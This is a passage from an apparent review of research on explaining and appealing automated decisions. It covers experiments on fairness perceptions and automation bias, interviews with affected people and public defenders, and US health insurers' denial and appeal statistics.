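In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) compared four styles of explanation for automated decisions. "Input influence" lists how much each factor counted for or against the person. "Sensitivity" gives a counterfactual explanation for each factor. "Case-based" describes a similar person from an earlier case, and "demographic" gives statistics about people of the same age, sex or income. In one scenario, an insurer denies a driver called Sarah its cheapest rate. The case-based explanation describes Claire, a customer with much the same habits who had an accident the following year.

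In the larger of two online experiments, 325 people each read 12 cases in which someone got bad news about a loan, a promotion, car insurance or a frozen bank account. Each participant saw one style of explanation throughout, or none. They rated on five-point scales whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and whether the person deserved the result. The style made little difference, though it somewhat affected whether the process seemed fair in the loan cases and whether the factors seemed appropriate. In the other experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each with a different style of explanation. The style mattered more here, and case-based explanations did worst, especially compared with sensitivity-based ones. But most people get one letter from one lender, so the larger experiment is closer to Ruth's situation.

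Binns and colleagues also asked 19 people to think aloud as they read the cases. Some were willing to endorse a refusal if it came with a realistic alternative, such as the extra income that would have secured the loan. Ruth's letter about earning $40,000 offers such an alternative, so it could well make the refusal feel fairer to her while hiding the error.

The experiments could not have detected this problem because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a working model, and measured understanding by asking participants how well they thought they understood. People who felt they understood the process were also somewhat more likely to think the applicant deserved the result (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match). Someone in Ruth's position who wrongly feels she understands a decision may also be more likely to think she deserved it.

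People also find a system fairer when it decides in their favour. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, that the site was testing an algorithm to award a qualification that often leads to better pay. They then told each worker, at random, that he or she had passed or failed. Passing raised workers' fairness ratings more than learning that the algorithm made errors at similar rates across demographic groups. A care agency could therefore improve its satisfaction scores by approving more people, even if its tool remained biased.

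Lower ratings can be a good sign. When Wang and colleagues described the algorithm's development more openly, bias against particular groups lowered its ratings more. An agency that judged its letters only by how fair people found them might drop a letter that had helped people see what was wrong.

### Spotting what is wrong

To test whether people understand a system, researchers need to know the right answer. For *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore invented 10,000 job seekers and built common biases over age, gender and language into the data. An algorithm matched these invented job seekers to vacancies, and a dashboard showed how it treated different groups. The researchers asked 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 real job seekers to pick a characteristic and name the group that fared worst.

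Forty-two of the 70 participants identified the right group, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong. In a separate test of how the dashboard's scores worked, the median result rose only from 39.6 per cent before the tasks to 43.2 per cent afterwards. People's test results didn't predict whether they found the right group, because the dashboard made the worst scores easy to see and people could point to a group without knowing what the scores measured. The best predictor of success was how long they spent on the tasks.

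Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Their perceived understanding correlated only weakly with their test results (0.26), and much more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). The HR employees did no better than the job seekers. Seven people named a diagram of causes as the most helpful part of the dashboard, but two of them misread it in the test.

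So an agency learns little by asking people whether its letter was clear. Verheyden and colleagues recommend short quiz questions instead. Nora's agency could show a draft letter to a few dozen clients and ask them which answer on the form had lowered the score the most.

A dashboard that compares groups can reveal that one is disadvantaged, but it would not show Ruth the false default in her own file. A test closer to her situation would give people records about themselves, insert a false entry in half of the records, and vary the letter people receive. The researchers would count how many people found the false entry and how many complained about a correct record, because a letter that made everyone suspicious would not be an improvement.

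In a preliminary study reported in the doctoral thesis *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), 58 people compared explanations of a refused home loan and picked the ones they thought would best help the applicant contest the refusal. The most popular combined a counterfactual with a list of each factor's influence. That would be a good choice for Ruth, because the list would show that she lost ten points for a default she never had. But the study measured only preferences, and didn't test whether the combination helps people find errors.

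### Whether an appeal changes anything

Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020), in an early study called *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several ways of appealing against automated decisions to remove social media content. No form of appeal made people rate the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control, than having no appeal. The appeals that participants wrote suggest one reason. Participants disputed the decision, but they also objected to the system's inconsistency, the use of automation and the whole purpose of moderating content, and an appeal about a single post can't settle those broader objections.

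Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations, human oversight and appeals together. Their 267 online participants read about Kim, whose bank had refused a loan for either a house or a holiday, depending on the version. Some versions explained the refusal. In some, a bank employee checked the algorithm's decision whenever the algorithm's confidence was low. Kim either had no appeal, could object and send new information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a different human to make a new decision using the same information.

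Explanations made the bank's information seem fairer, and appeals made its procedure seem fairer. The thesis reports these effects as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. The values were 0.22 for explanations and 0.14 for appeals, both large by the usual rules of thumb.

The result for appeals is less impressive than it first appears. The researchers measured how fair the procedure seemed by averaging seven ratings, each on a scale from −3 to 3. One was whether the decision could be corrected, and appeals had by far their largest effect on that rating (0.46). This is unsurprising, because participants had just read that Kim could appeal. Two of the other ratings are better measures of whether the appeal seemed worth having.

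| Average rating | No appeal | Object and add information | New decision by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim has a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim has influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Even with an appeal, participants tended to think that Kim had no real voice or influence. People can see that an appeal exists and still doubt that it would help them. This helps to reconcile the study with the one on social media, where appeals did not increase people's sense of control.

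Human oversight made no detectable difference to how fair participants thought the procedure was. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Participants may have been right, because this kind of oversight would not have helped Ruth. A default on her file would not have made the algorithm's prediction uncertain, so the employee would never have seen her case.

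A later experiment had partly different results. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with an algorithm was more capable and better intentioned than an algorithm alone. Those who thought the decision-maker capable and honest also tended to rate the process as fairer. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ. The setting (a city rather than a bank) or the questions asked may explain it, or people may prefer an official who weighs each case to one who steps in only when the software is unsure.

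People generally say they would prefer a human to review an algorithm's decision. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suspected that people expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, participants with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly, which fits that explanation. If it is right, people reasonably prefer human review because they expect a better chance of winning, but their preference isn't evidence that human reviewers are more accurate. A reviewer who is easy to sway would also reverse some correct decisions.

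### Answering for someone else

It made sense to use a fictional person, Kim, because the experiment on Mechanical Turk suggests that participants' annoyance at losing a loan they imagined as their own might have hidden any effect of the letter. But for Nora, what matters most is losing fourteen hours of help a week. Removing the reaction to a personal loss helps researchers compare the letters, but they can't tell how much either letter would matter to her.

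The study of Kim's loan also compared a home loan with a holiday loan to test whether the stakes matter. Participants agreed that the home loan was more serious, yet explanations and appeals had about the same effect in both cases. Because both losses were imaginary, this result doesn't show whether real stakes matter. Half the participants finished in under eight minutes, earning about $1.50. Nobody had to find a document, meet a deadline or wait months for a reply.

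Real stakes could change the results in either direction. Nora has far more reason than paid participants to read every line of the form, so she might spot an error that most of them would miss. But she is also ill, tired and worried about annoying the agency that pays for her care, which might keep her from appealing. Clicking "I would appeal" in an experiment is very weak evidence of how many people would actually appeal. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no personal consequences and could not ask for a review.

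The samples are narrow too. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 23 of which took place in the United States alone. Only two of the single-country studies came from outside the West, one from South Korea and one from China. Verheyden and colleagues recruited people who were fluent in English and had a good record of completing online tasks. People who can't manage an online form are unlikely to take part in such a study, but they may well depend on a benefits agency.

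An agency could get much better evidence by sending its real clients different letters at random and counting the appeals and reversals that followed. It could also measure understanding by phoning some clients and asking what they thought had decided their case.

### How good a reviewer has to be

An appeal corrects an error only if the reviewer recognises it, and reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. On the invented platform in the previous section, the software flagged nine fraudulent drivers for every innocent one. Reviewing every flagged case therefore reduces errors only if reviewers clear innocent drivers at more than nine times the rate at which they clear fraudulent ones. If they clear 5 per cent of the fraudulent drivers, for example, they must clear more than 45 per cent of the innocent ones.

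It is easier for reviewers to do more good than harm on appeals, because people who know they are innocent are more likely to complain, so more of the flags under review are wrong. Among the drivers who complained, there were only three correct flags for every wrong one, so the same reviewers would need to clear just over 15 per cent of the innocent drivers. A mediocre reviewer might therefore be useful on appeal even if they would do harm by checking every case.

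The main worry about reviewers is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence points against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were much less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 per cent to about 46 per cent.

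The participants were professionals doing a familiar task, so the result is more persuasive than one from paid laypeople. But they were not hearing appeals, and no patient was there to dispute the suggestion.

Officials may defer no more to a computer than to a colleague. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. This is only mildly reassuring, because a reviewer who trusts every first assessment will miss the same errors whether they come from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants also took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them warier of algorithms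 than usual.

Staff can also catch errors in real work. A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The decisions had real consequences for families, but the study was not a randomised experiment. The workers also had information about the family beyond the score.

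*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI system, and to do worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. So the Psyche essay is right that adding a person often makes a good algorithm's results worse, though that may not hold for appeals like Nora's, which bring in evidence the tool lacked.

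### What helps reviewers catch errors

Agencies often try to improve review by explaining the algorithm's output to the reviewer. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this by asking people to identify someone's occupation from a short biography and an AI system's recommendation. The explanations highlighted words that had influenced the recommendation. They changed how fair people thought the system was, and people who thought it fairer tended to follow it more. But the explanations did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. An explanation that makes a system seem fair can therefore give reviewers a reason to stop checking its recommendations.

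Explanations are more useful when they make an AI's answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the explanation made checking it much quicker than solving the maze themselves. They also checked more carefully when more money was at stake. Reviewers with many files to clear in little time have an incentive to check less carefully.

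Making people think before they see an AI system's advice also helps them catch its errors. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI system. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask to see it. These participants followed bad advice less often than those who received a recommendation with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. An agency that let its reviewers choose their own software might well end up with a design that helps them catch fewer errors.

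Another possibility is to tell the decision-maker what fairness requires. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with parole decisions. Explanations about fairness improved the share of parole denials that were correct, but had a negligible effect on overall accuracy. An invented example shows how both results can occur together. If 40 of 100 prisoners would reoffend and a panel denies parole to 50 people, 30 of them rightly, it makes 70 correct decisions in all. If it denies parole to only 30 people, 20 of them rightly, it still makes 70 correct decisions, but the share of correct denials rises from 60 to 67 per cent. The number of people it wrongly keeps in prison falls from 20 to 10, while the number it releases who reoffend rises from 10 to 20. The same overall accuracy can therefore be much better or worse for the people affected.

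Language models make checking harder in one respect, because they can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 online workers checked factual claims using either a language model's explanations or search results. Those given explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, though workers still did no better than with search results.

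*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with 308 participants. People relied more on a model's answer, right or wrong, when it came with an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers if the model gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give reviewers fewer signs that an answer is wrong.

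Neither study involved appeals, but both suggest what Ruth's reviewer should see. If a language model summarises her file as "previous default, moderate income", the reviewer has little reason to doubt it, but if the summary links to the original credit record, the reviewer can compare the name and date of birth with Ruth's own. This check would take about a minute, and it would be worth requiring it before the reviewer sees the model's recommendation.

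## Interviews with affected people, advocates and officials

Most participants in those experiments judged a letter about someone else's loan. Interviewers can instead ask people what they would want to know about a decision, whom they would turn to and why they might give up.

### Asking why

Amsterdam designed a risk score to help find illegal holiday lets. When someone reports an address, the system estimates the probability that the owner is breaking the rules, and officials decide whether to investigate. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked 21 people who had rented out their homes, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain, how they would respond if such a system flagged them. The case was hypothetical because Amsterdam had not put the system into use by January 2024. Each participant read a realistic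 mock letter from their own city that gave a first warning, stated a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and allowed six weeks to object by phone.

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers showed them a list of features that had raised the risk score, such as the street code (+3.87), whether the report was anonymous (+2.5) and the floor area (+0.63). The list didn't help them much. One participant wanted to know whether the city was accusing them of breaking the rules or only saying that they might have. The same participant said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed."

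In the preliminary study of a refused home loan, by contrast, people liked a list of each factor's influence when it came with a counterfactual. The type of decision may explain the difference. A lender can refuse a loan because of the score alone, so a list of what went into the score gives the applicant something to dispute. A high score for illegal letting is only a reason for suspicion, so the owner wants evidence that someone broke the rules, which a street code can't provide.

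Participants wanted to contest different things depending on what they imagined had happened. An owner who had broken the rules would accept the warning if the city showed its evidence, and an owner with a licence could cite it. But an owner who had never rented out the home would have to prove that no rental had taken place, and some participants began to question the system itself only in this situation.

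Their knowledge of AI also affected what they wanted to know and challenge. Those who knew little mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how they would use the information. People with moderate knowledge asked about the data because they were concerned about privacy and bias. Only those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to dispute the weights or how the developers had built the model. Other AI professionals doubted that they could use such details in a challenge. Technical skill apparently wasn't enough without a sense of which design choices are open to argument.

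These interviews probably overstate how often people would object to a system. A few participants said they would not have read the information sheet about it if the interview hadn't required them to, and some raised concerns only after reading it. Outside an interview, many people would presumably never read the sheet, so a city that receives no complaints about its model shouldn't assume that people approve of it.

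In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let participants choose what to ask in 24 interviews, held in German with people from a job agency and from an apartment complex where mainly retirees live. Each participant had to decide whether an institution should adopt either an algorithm that predicts job prospects or a health-monitoring wristband for older people in care. People who saw high risks tended to ask why anyone wanted to use the system, while those who saw low risks tended to ask how it worked. Even if Nora's agency published every scoring rule, a worried client might still not know whether the tool is there to save money.

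The answers made participants more confident, but they still had trouble finding information and judging how well they understood it. Some tried to let someone else understand it for them. Because participants were deciding whether to adopt a system, the results may apply better to consultation than to an appeal, where people need facts about their own case.

### Help from someone who knows the office

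Relying on someone else to understand a decision can work well. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed people who had dealt with real delays and refusals. Near Chennai, in India, they spoke to 20 applicants from the Irula, a tribal community, and to nine officials, lawyers and NGO workers. Near Boston, they spoke to six people who had sought or received housing assistance and to nine case managers, lawyers and housing authority staff. Neither service used an algorithm. The researchers chose them to learn what people already struggle with, because public bodies are developing algorithms to allocate housing help.

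The Irula applicants were seeking a *patta*, the land deed a family needs before it can build a house. The process took years. Applicants lost income when they travelled to government offices, and officials sometimes claimed never to have received their papers. The NGO's coordinators, who were Irula themselves, assembled the applications, did most of the following up with officials and told families when they had to appear in person. They also introduced themselves to each new official and learned from these contacts how to handle unusual cases, such as a claim to land whose owner had died. Some applicants had earlier gone to an official on their own and still didn't know the procedure after several attempts.

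In the Boston area, people generally had ten days to answer the housing authority's letters. One case manager noticed that staff were asking a client for information that the state's rules didn't require. An undocumented immigrant who couldn't produce it might otherwise have been refused.

Another client, an immigrant from El Salvador, was reluctant to appeal when the authority denied her priority for housing. She was grateful to be allowed to live in the United States and didn't want to "stir up trouble". Her case manager guided her through the appeal and she won. "I still don't understand actually why we were denied," she told the researchers. Her case manager had understood the decision for her, so anyone who judged her chances of winning by quizzing her on the refusal letter would have badly underestimated them.

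Fear stopped people in both places from speaking up, though it had different effects. Women in one Indian village said that, unlike educated people, they couldn't speak well or courageously to officials. Residents of one village were afraid because, they said, a village council leader had pushed them down the queue for government housing for not supporting him in an election. The Irula applicants were still willing to contest decisions, especially together, for example through letters from several families. In the Boston area, frightened people were more likely not to appeal at all.

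Karusala and colleagues call this help "accompaniment", a term from the physician Paul Farmer. The helper stays with a task until the person they are helping considers it finished. An advice line that explained the form and then closed the case would not be providing accompaniment. The researchers conclude that transparent information is necessary but doesn't by itself enable people to contest a decision.

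The deployer could provide some of the help. The housing authority's executive director said that some appeals took place just so that staff could sit down with an applicant and explain exactly what an application needed. If the authority explained this before refusing an applicant, it could avoid both the refusal and the appeal.

Many of the home-owners in Yurrita and colleagues' study also wanted outside help, though all had university degrees. They asked for a third party with legal and technical knowledge. One described this person as "Someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system." They said little about using lawyers in the challenge itself. This doesn't mean they thought lawyers unnecessary, because the researchers had told them that contesting meant a process inside the organisation rather than a court case.

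### Defence lawyers and forensic software

Defendants in American criminal cases have a right to a lawyer, so they should not have to find an advocate themselves. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defence, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. They asked about software the government uses to convict people, such as facial recognition, gunshot detection and probabilistic genotyping, which analyses DNA samples too complex to interpret by hand.

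A laboratory analyst using genotyping software enters the crime-scene sample, the defendant's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people left DNA in the sample. The software compares two hypotheses, for example that the DNA came from the defendant and two strangers, or that it came from three strangers. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA evidence would be 1,000 times more likely under the first hypothesis than under the second. It doesn't mean that the defendant is 1,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent, although a juror could easily take it that way. The ratio may also change if the analyst assumes that four people left DNA instead of three, and a lawyer who doesn't know this won't think to ask for the analysis to be rerun.

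Many lawyers have no time to learn it. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost 75 per cent of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 misdemeanours or 150 felonies per lawyer per year. A 2019 report described lawyers in New Orleans who had until recently handled as many as 19,000 misdemeanours a year, which left about seven minutes per client.

The interviewees therefore relied heavily on expert witnesses and specialist colleagues, who told them which records to request, looked for flaws in the results and helped them explain those flaws in court. But outside experts who were available and willing were hard to find, and offices had too little money to hire their own. Pi and colleagues recommend shared collections of documented harms and reusable legal and technical tools, which would at least save each lawyer from having to start from scratch.

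Shared tools would help less with access to the software. Several interviewees described cases in which a judge allowed the defence to examine a tool rigorously, and the prosecutor or the software company responded by withdrawing the evidence. This may be an excellent result for the defendant, but the defence never gets to examine the tool, and other prosecutors can still use it. A defence lawyer's duty is to her client, so even a good one can hardly object to the withdrawal in the hope of exposing a fault that affects other people.

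Interviewees also complained that judges and jurors trusted the software too readily. They may be right, but defence lawyers have an interest in saying so, and the study didn't include judges or prosecutors. The withdrawals would be easier to confirm, because court records should show when a prosecutor dropped the evidence and what the judge had just ordered. Jin and Salehi also warn against treating the lawyers' views as a substitute for the defendants' own. A defendant in jail might prefer a quick plea deal to months of argument about software.

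### What officials and experts expect

In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on a set of voluntary AI ethics principles, including contestability. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions, out of 116, that mentioned contestability or related ideas such as appeals and compensation. The contributors, who included public bodies, companies, universities, community groups and individuals, agreed that contestability is about protecting individuals, but not on exactly what it is. They also thought that contesting an AI decision required the same processes as contesting a human one.

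Lyons and colleagues found no clear differences between sectors. That is a little surprising, since a bank and a community group would seem to want different things from an appeals process. One possible reason is that the principles were voluntary, so a company could support contestability without committing to pay for reviewers. A drawback of treating machine and human decisions alike is that an ordinary appeal can leave in place a faulty rule like the one behind Nora's score.

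Some people who build AI systems had a narrower idea of contestability. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) reports interviews with designers and developers, one of whom took it to mean that the user could overrule the system's recommendation. The user of a decision-support system is generally on the deployer's staff, so this, like the override that Australia's care assessors wanted, gives affected people no way to challenge a decision themselves. Another interviewee doubted that clients could critically evaluate an output or contest it. A third said that a team can't easily rerun everything under different assumptions. If so, the best time to challenge an assumption is before the system is finished, when few affected people know that it exists.

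Officials in Amsterdam expected difficulties for both citizens and civil servants. Alfrink and colleagues interviewed civil servants there who worked with a public AI system. They prompted discussion with a speculative design, an imagined system that was easier to contest. One problem, Jin and Salehi report, was that citizens may find it hard to understand measures of a model's performance. According to Yurrita and colleagues, the study also identified limits on civil servants' capacity and shortages of resources. The home-owners wanted a patient human reviewer who understood AI, and a city with these problems would struggle to provide many such reviewers.

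For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) consulted 14 experts in AI regulation and design from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards that named ways of explaining or contesting a decision. They then considered an algorithm that France's family benefits agency, the CAF, uses to detect welfare fraud, from the viewpoints of the agency and a fictional claimant who had been flagged.

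The experts distinguished explanations that describe a system from explanations that justify it, and individual challenges from collective ones. They also stressed that neither explanations nor challenges work if the policy behind the system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. The invented claimant might get clear reasons and a fair review of her file but still have no way to object to the agency's decision to score claimants for suspicion. A collective challenge seems better suited to that objection because it doesn't depend on whether her score was wrong.

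### Whom the interviewers reached

These researchers mostly used purposive samples, choosing people who were likely to have something useful to say. Yurrita and colleagues recruited seven people at each of three levels of AI knowledge. This helped them see what difference that knowledge made, but the three levels aren't equally common among the public. Their participants also owned or rented homes that they could let to tourists. Poorer people may need at least as much help, and may have reasons for staying silent that these participants wouldn't have thought to mention.

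Karusala and colleagues reached poorer people, but mostly through organisations that help them. In the Boston area, they started with lawyers and case managers, who introduced them to applicants, and they also put up flyers. In India, the NGO arranged many of the meetings and one of its workers translated from Tamil. Applicants may therefore have been reluctant to criticise the NGO, and people no organisation had ever helped were probably under-represented. The Australian submissions came mostly from academics and companies, and Lyons and colleagues note that vulnerable communities were largely missing.

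A single interview can disprove a general claim. The woman from El Salvador won her appeal without understanding the refusal, so people don't always have to understand a decision to contest it successfully. Interviews can also show why an obstacle has the effect it does, as with the villagers who feared a council leader's revenge.

Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common an obstacle is. Yurrita and colleagues stopped recruiting when further interviews produced little that was new, which is normal practice and works reasonably well for common problems. If one affected person in ten faced a problem, a random sample of 21 would include at least one such person about 89 per cent of the time. For a problem affecting one person in fifty, the chance would be only 35 per cent. A purposive sample could do better or worse, depending on whom the researchers invited.

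A survey can reach more people. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of them had difficulties. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users complained that they never received a reply. These appeals were real, unlike the home-owners' imaginary one, but people with bad experiences may be more likely to answer such a survey.

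Researchers need a representative sample to estimate how many people know that an AI system shaped a decision about them, and how many would know how to complain. The Dutch survey partly answers the second question, since it found that nearly two in five people didn't know they could ask for human intervention. The first is harder to answer because people can't report a system they have never heard of. Researchers would have to draw the sample from a deployer's records and compare people's answers with those records.

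### Who should do the work

The groups disagree most about who should find and correct errors. Yurrita and colleagues' participants valued the right to contest a decision but agreed that they were not responsible for correcting an AI system's mistakes. One wanted the city's employees to contest the system's output "before they send you the letter". Another proposed that the city contact the owner to explain and discuss its suspicion before issuing any warning. If the suspicion proved wrong, the city would stop the system from flagging that person again. A few participants wanted compensation for the time they would lose to a false accusation.

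The Australian contributors asked for the same processes that people use to challenge human decisions. That would leave most of the work of getting a decision corrected with the affected person, who usually has to start an appeal. The developer who wanted users to be able to overrule the system would give that work to the deployer's staff. Public defenders already do it and mainly need time, experts and access. They can't easily leave it to the prosecution, because the prosecution is trying to win the case.

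A sensible division would depend partly on who has the missing fact. A city can search its own licence register, so an owner with a valid licence should never receive a warning. But the register won't show that the supposed tourists were the owner's cousins, so the city would have to ask. If it flagged 1,200 owners a year and spent 20 minutes on the phone with each, the calls would take 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one employee's time. That seems reasonable when the penalty is €21,750, though a city may have adopted the score because it was short of staff.

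Checks by the deployer's own staff are less reassuring when the deployer gains from the error, as in Nora's case. She needs help from someone whose job doesn't depend on the agency, and most people in her position can't pay for it. Karusala and colleagues want public services to take on more of the burden of preventing refusals and helping people contest them. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public bodies could fund groups of affected people while keeping the groups independent of the deployer.

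An organisation may struggle to stay independent of officials even if it takes no public money. The coordinators near Chennai got results partly because officials knew them. An organisation that needs an official's goodwill for future applications may hesitate to accuse him of mishandling a current one. A legal aid office that rarely deals with him could criticise him more freely, but it might not know about the exception for land whose owner has died.

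Some homeowners thought challenging the system itself would be more feasible if people acted together. One said they wouldn't immediately try to discredit the AI if nobody else in their social circle had received a letter. But people who receive these letters have no easy way to find one another. The city can't simply give out their names, though it could print the contact details of an independent advice group on every letter.

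## Appeal records: how often people challenge decisions and win

Appeal records cover millions of decisions, so unlike interviews they can show how many people object. But deployers usually compile the records themselves, and most records don't show whether AI was involved in a decision. Some of the largest datasets come from American health insurers, which often require approval before treatment (prior authorisation).

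### Refusals by American health insurers

Medicare is the public insurance for Americans who are over 65 or disabled. More than half of its members belong to private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. In 2024 these plans ruled on nearly 53 million requests for prior authorisation and refused 4.1 million of them in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed their decisions, at least partly, in 80.7 per cent of those appeals. Some 380,000 refusals, about 9 per cent of the total, were therefore reversed at least partly, while the other 3.7 million stood.

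Insurers must now also post some of these rates on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gathers the 2025 figures from the largest companies. Medicare Advantage plans refused 12 per cent of standard requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. The figures were 14 and 47 per cent in Medicaid plans run by private companies, and 18 and 43 per cent in the federal marketplace, where people buy their own insurance.

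Refusals in Medicare Advantage rose from 7.7 per cent of requests in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2025, and fewer appeals succeeded, but much of the change may come from how KFF calculated the figures. For 2024, KFF had the number of requests. For 2025, insurers had to publish only percentages, so KFF weighted them by each insurer's membership. In 2024, UnitedHealth received one request per member and refused 12.8 per cent, while Elevance received three per member and refused 4.2 per cent. If each had a million members, their combined refusal rate would be 6.4 per cent, but weighting by membership would give 8.5 per cent. The 2025 appeal figures also leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers.

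People appeal far less often when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment they have already had. Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or 0.3 per cent, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers upheld 66 per cent of the appealed denials, so appeals reversed roughly one in every thousand denials overall.

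Some of the 85 million denials are not losses, so the figure is probably less bad than it sounds. A quarter of the recorded reasons for denial were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and only 5 per cent concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary. A clinic can fix many paperwork problems by sending the claim again, and if the insurer then pays, it doesn't count the claim as denied. But if the clinic files a new claim instead, the old one still counts as a denial even when the insurer pays the new one.

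Patients who lost an appeal to their insurer could sometimes take the case to an independent reviewer, and at least 5,881 did, about 4 per cent of those whose denials the insurer had upheld. This was the only stage at which someone other than the insurer made the decision, but KFF couldn't work out how often patients won because the government withholds small numbers.

None of these figures separates AI-assisted decisions from the rest. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of commercial insurers in a survey by state insurance regulators said they used AI tools, but insurers have consistently denied using AI to refuse prior authorisation. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS refused a disproportionate share of requests for care after a hospital stay. CEPR, a think tank, says internal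 documents showed the companies using AI and machine learning tools to deny more claims. The federal appeal data aren't broken down by type of treatment, so nobody can identify the appeals over care after a hospital stay. A bill before Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or refuse using technology such as AI.

### What a high overturn rate leaves open

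In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need nursing care after leaving hospital. The families allege that the company reverses more than 90 per cent of the coverage refusals that people appeal, and on that basis they put the software's error rate at 90 per cent. They also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Even if both figures are right, the 90 per cent covers only appealed refusals, which are probably wrong more often than the rest.

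The figure that matters to patients is the correction rate:

correction rate = (appeal rate among wrong decisions) × (success rate of those appeals)

Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them wrongly. Patients appeal 100 of the wrong refusals and win 80. They also appeal 90 of the correct refusals, and reviewers mistakenly reverse nine. The overturn rate is 89 out of 190, or 47 per cent. But patients appealed only 10 per cent of the wrong refusals and won 80 per cent of those appeals, so the correction rate is only 8 per cent.

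Now suppose that only 200 of the refusals were wrong and that the appeals were exactly the same.

| | 1,000 wrong refusals | 200 wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals appealed, and reversed | 100, and 80 | 100, and 80 |
| Correct refusals appealed, and reversed | 90, and 9 | 90, and 9 |
| Overturn rate | 47% | 47% |
| Correction rate | 8% | 40% |
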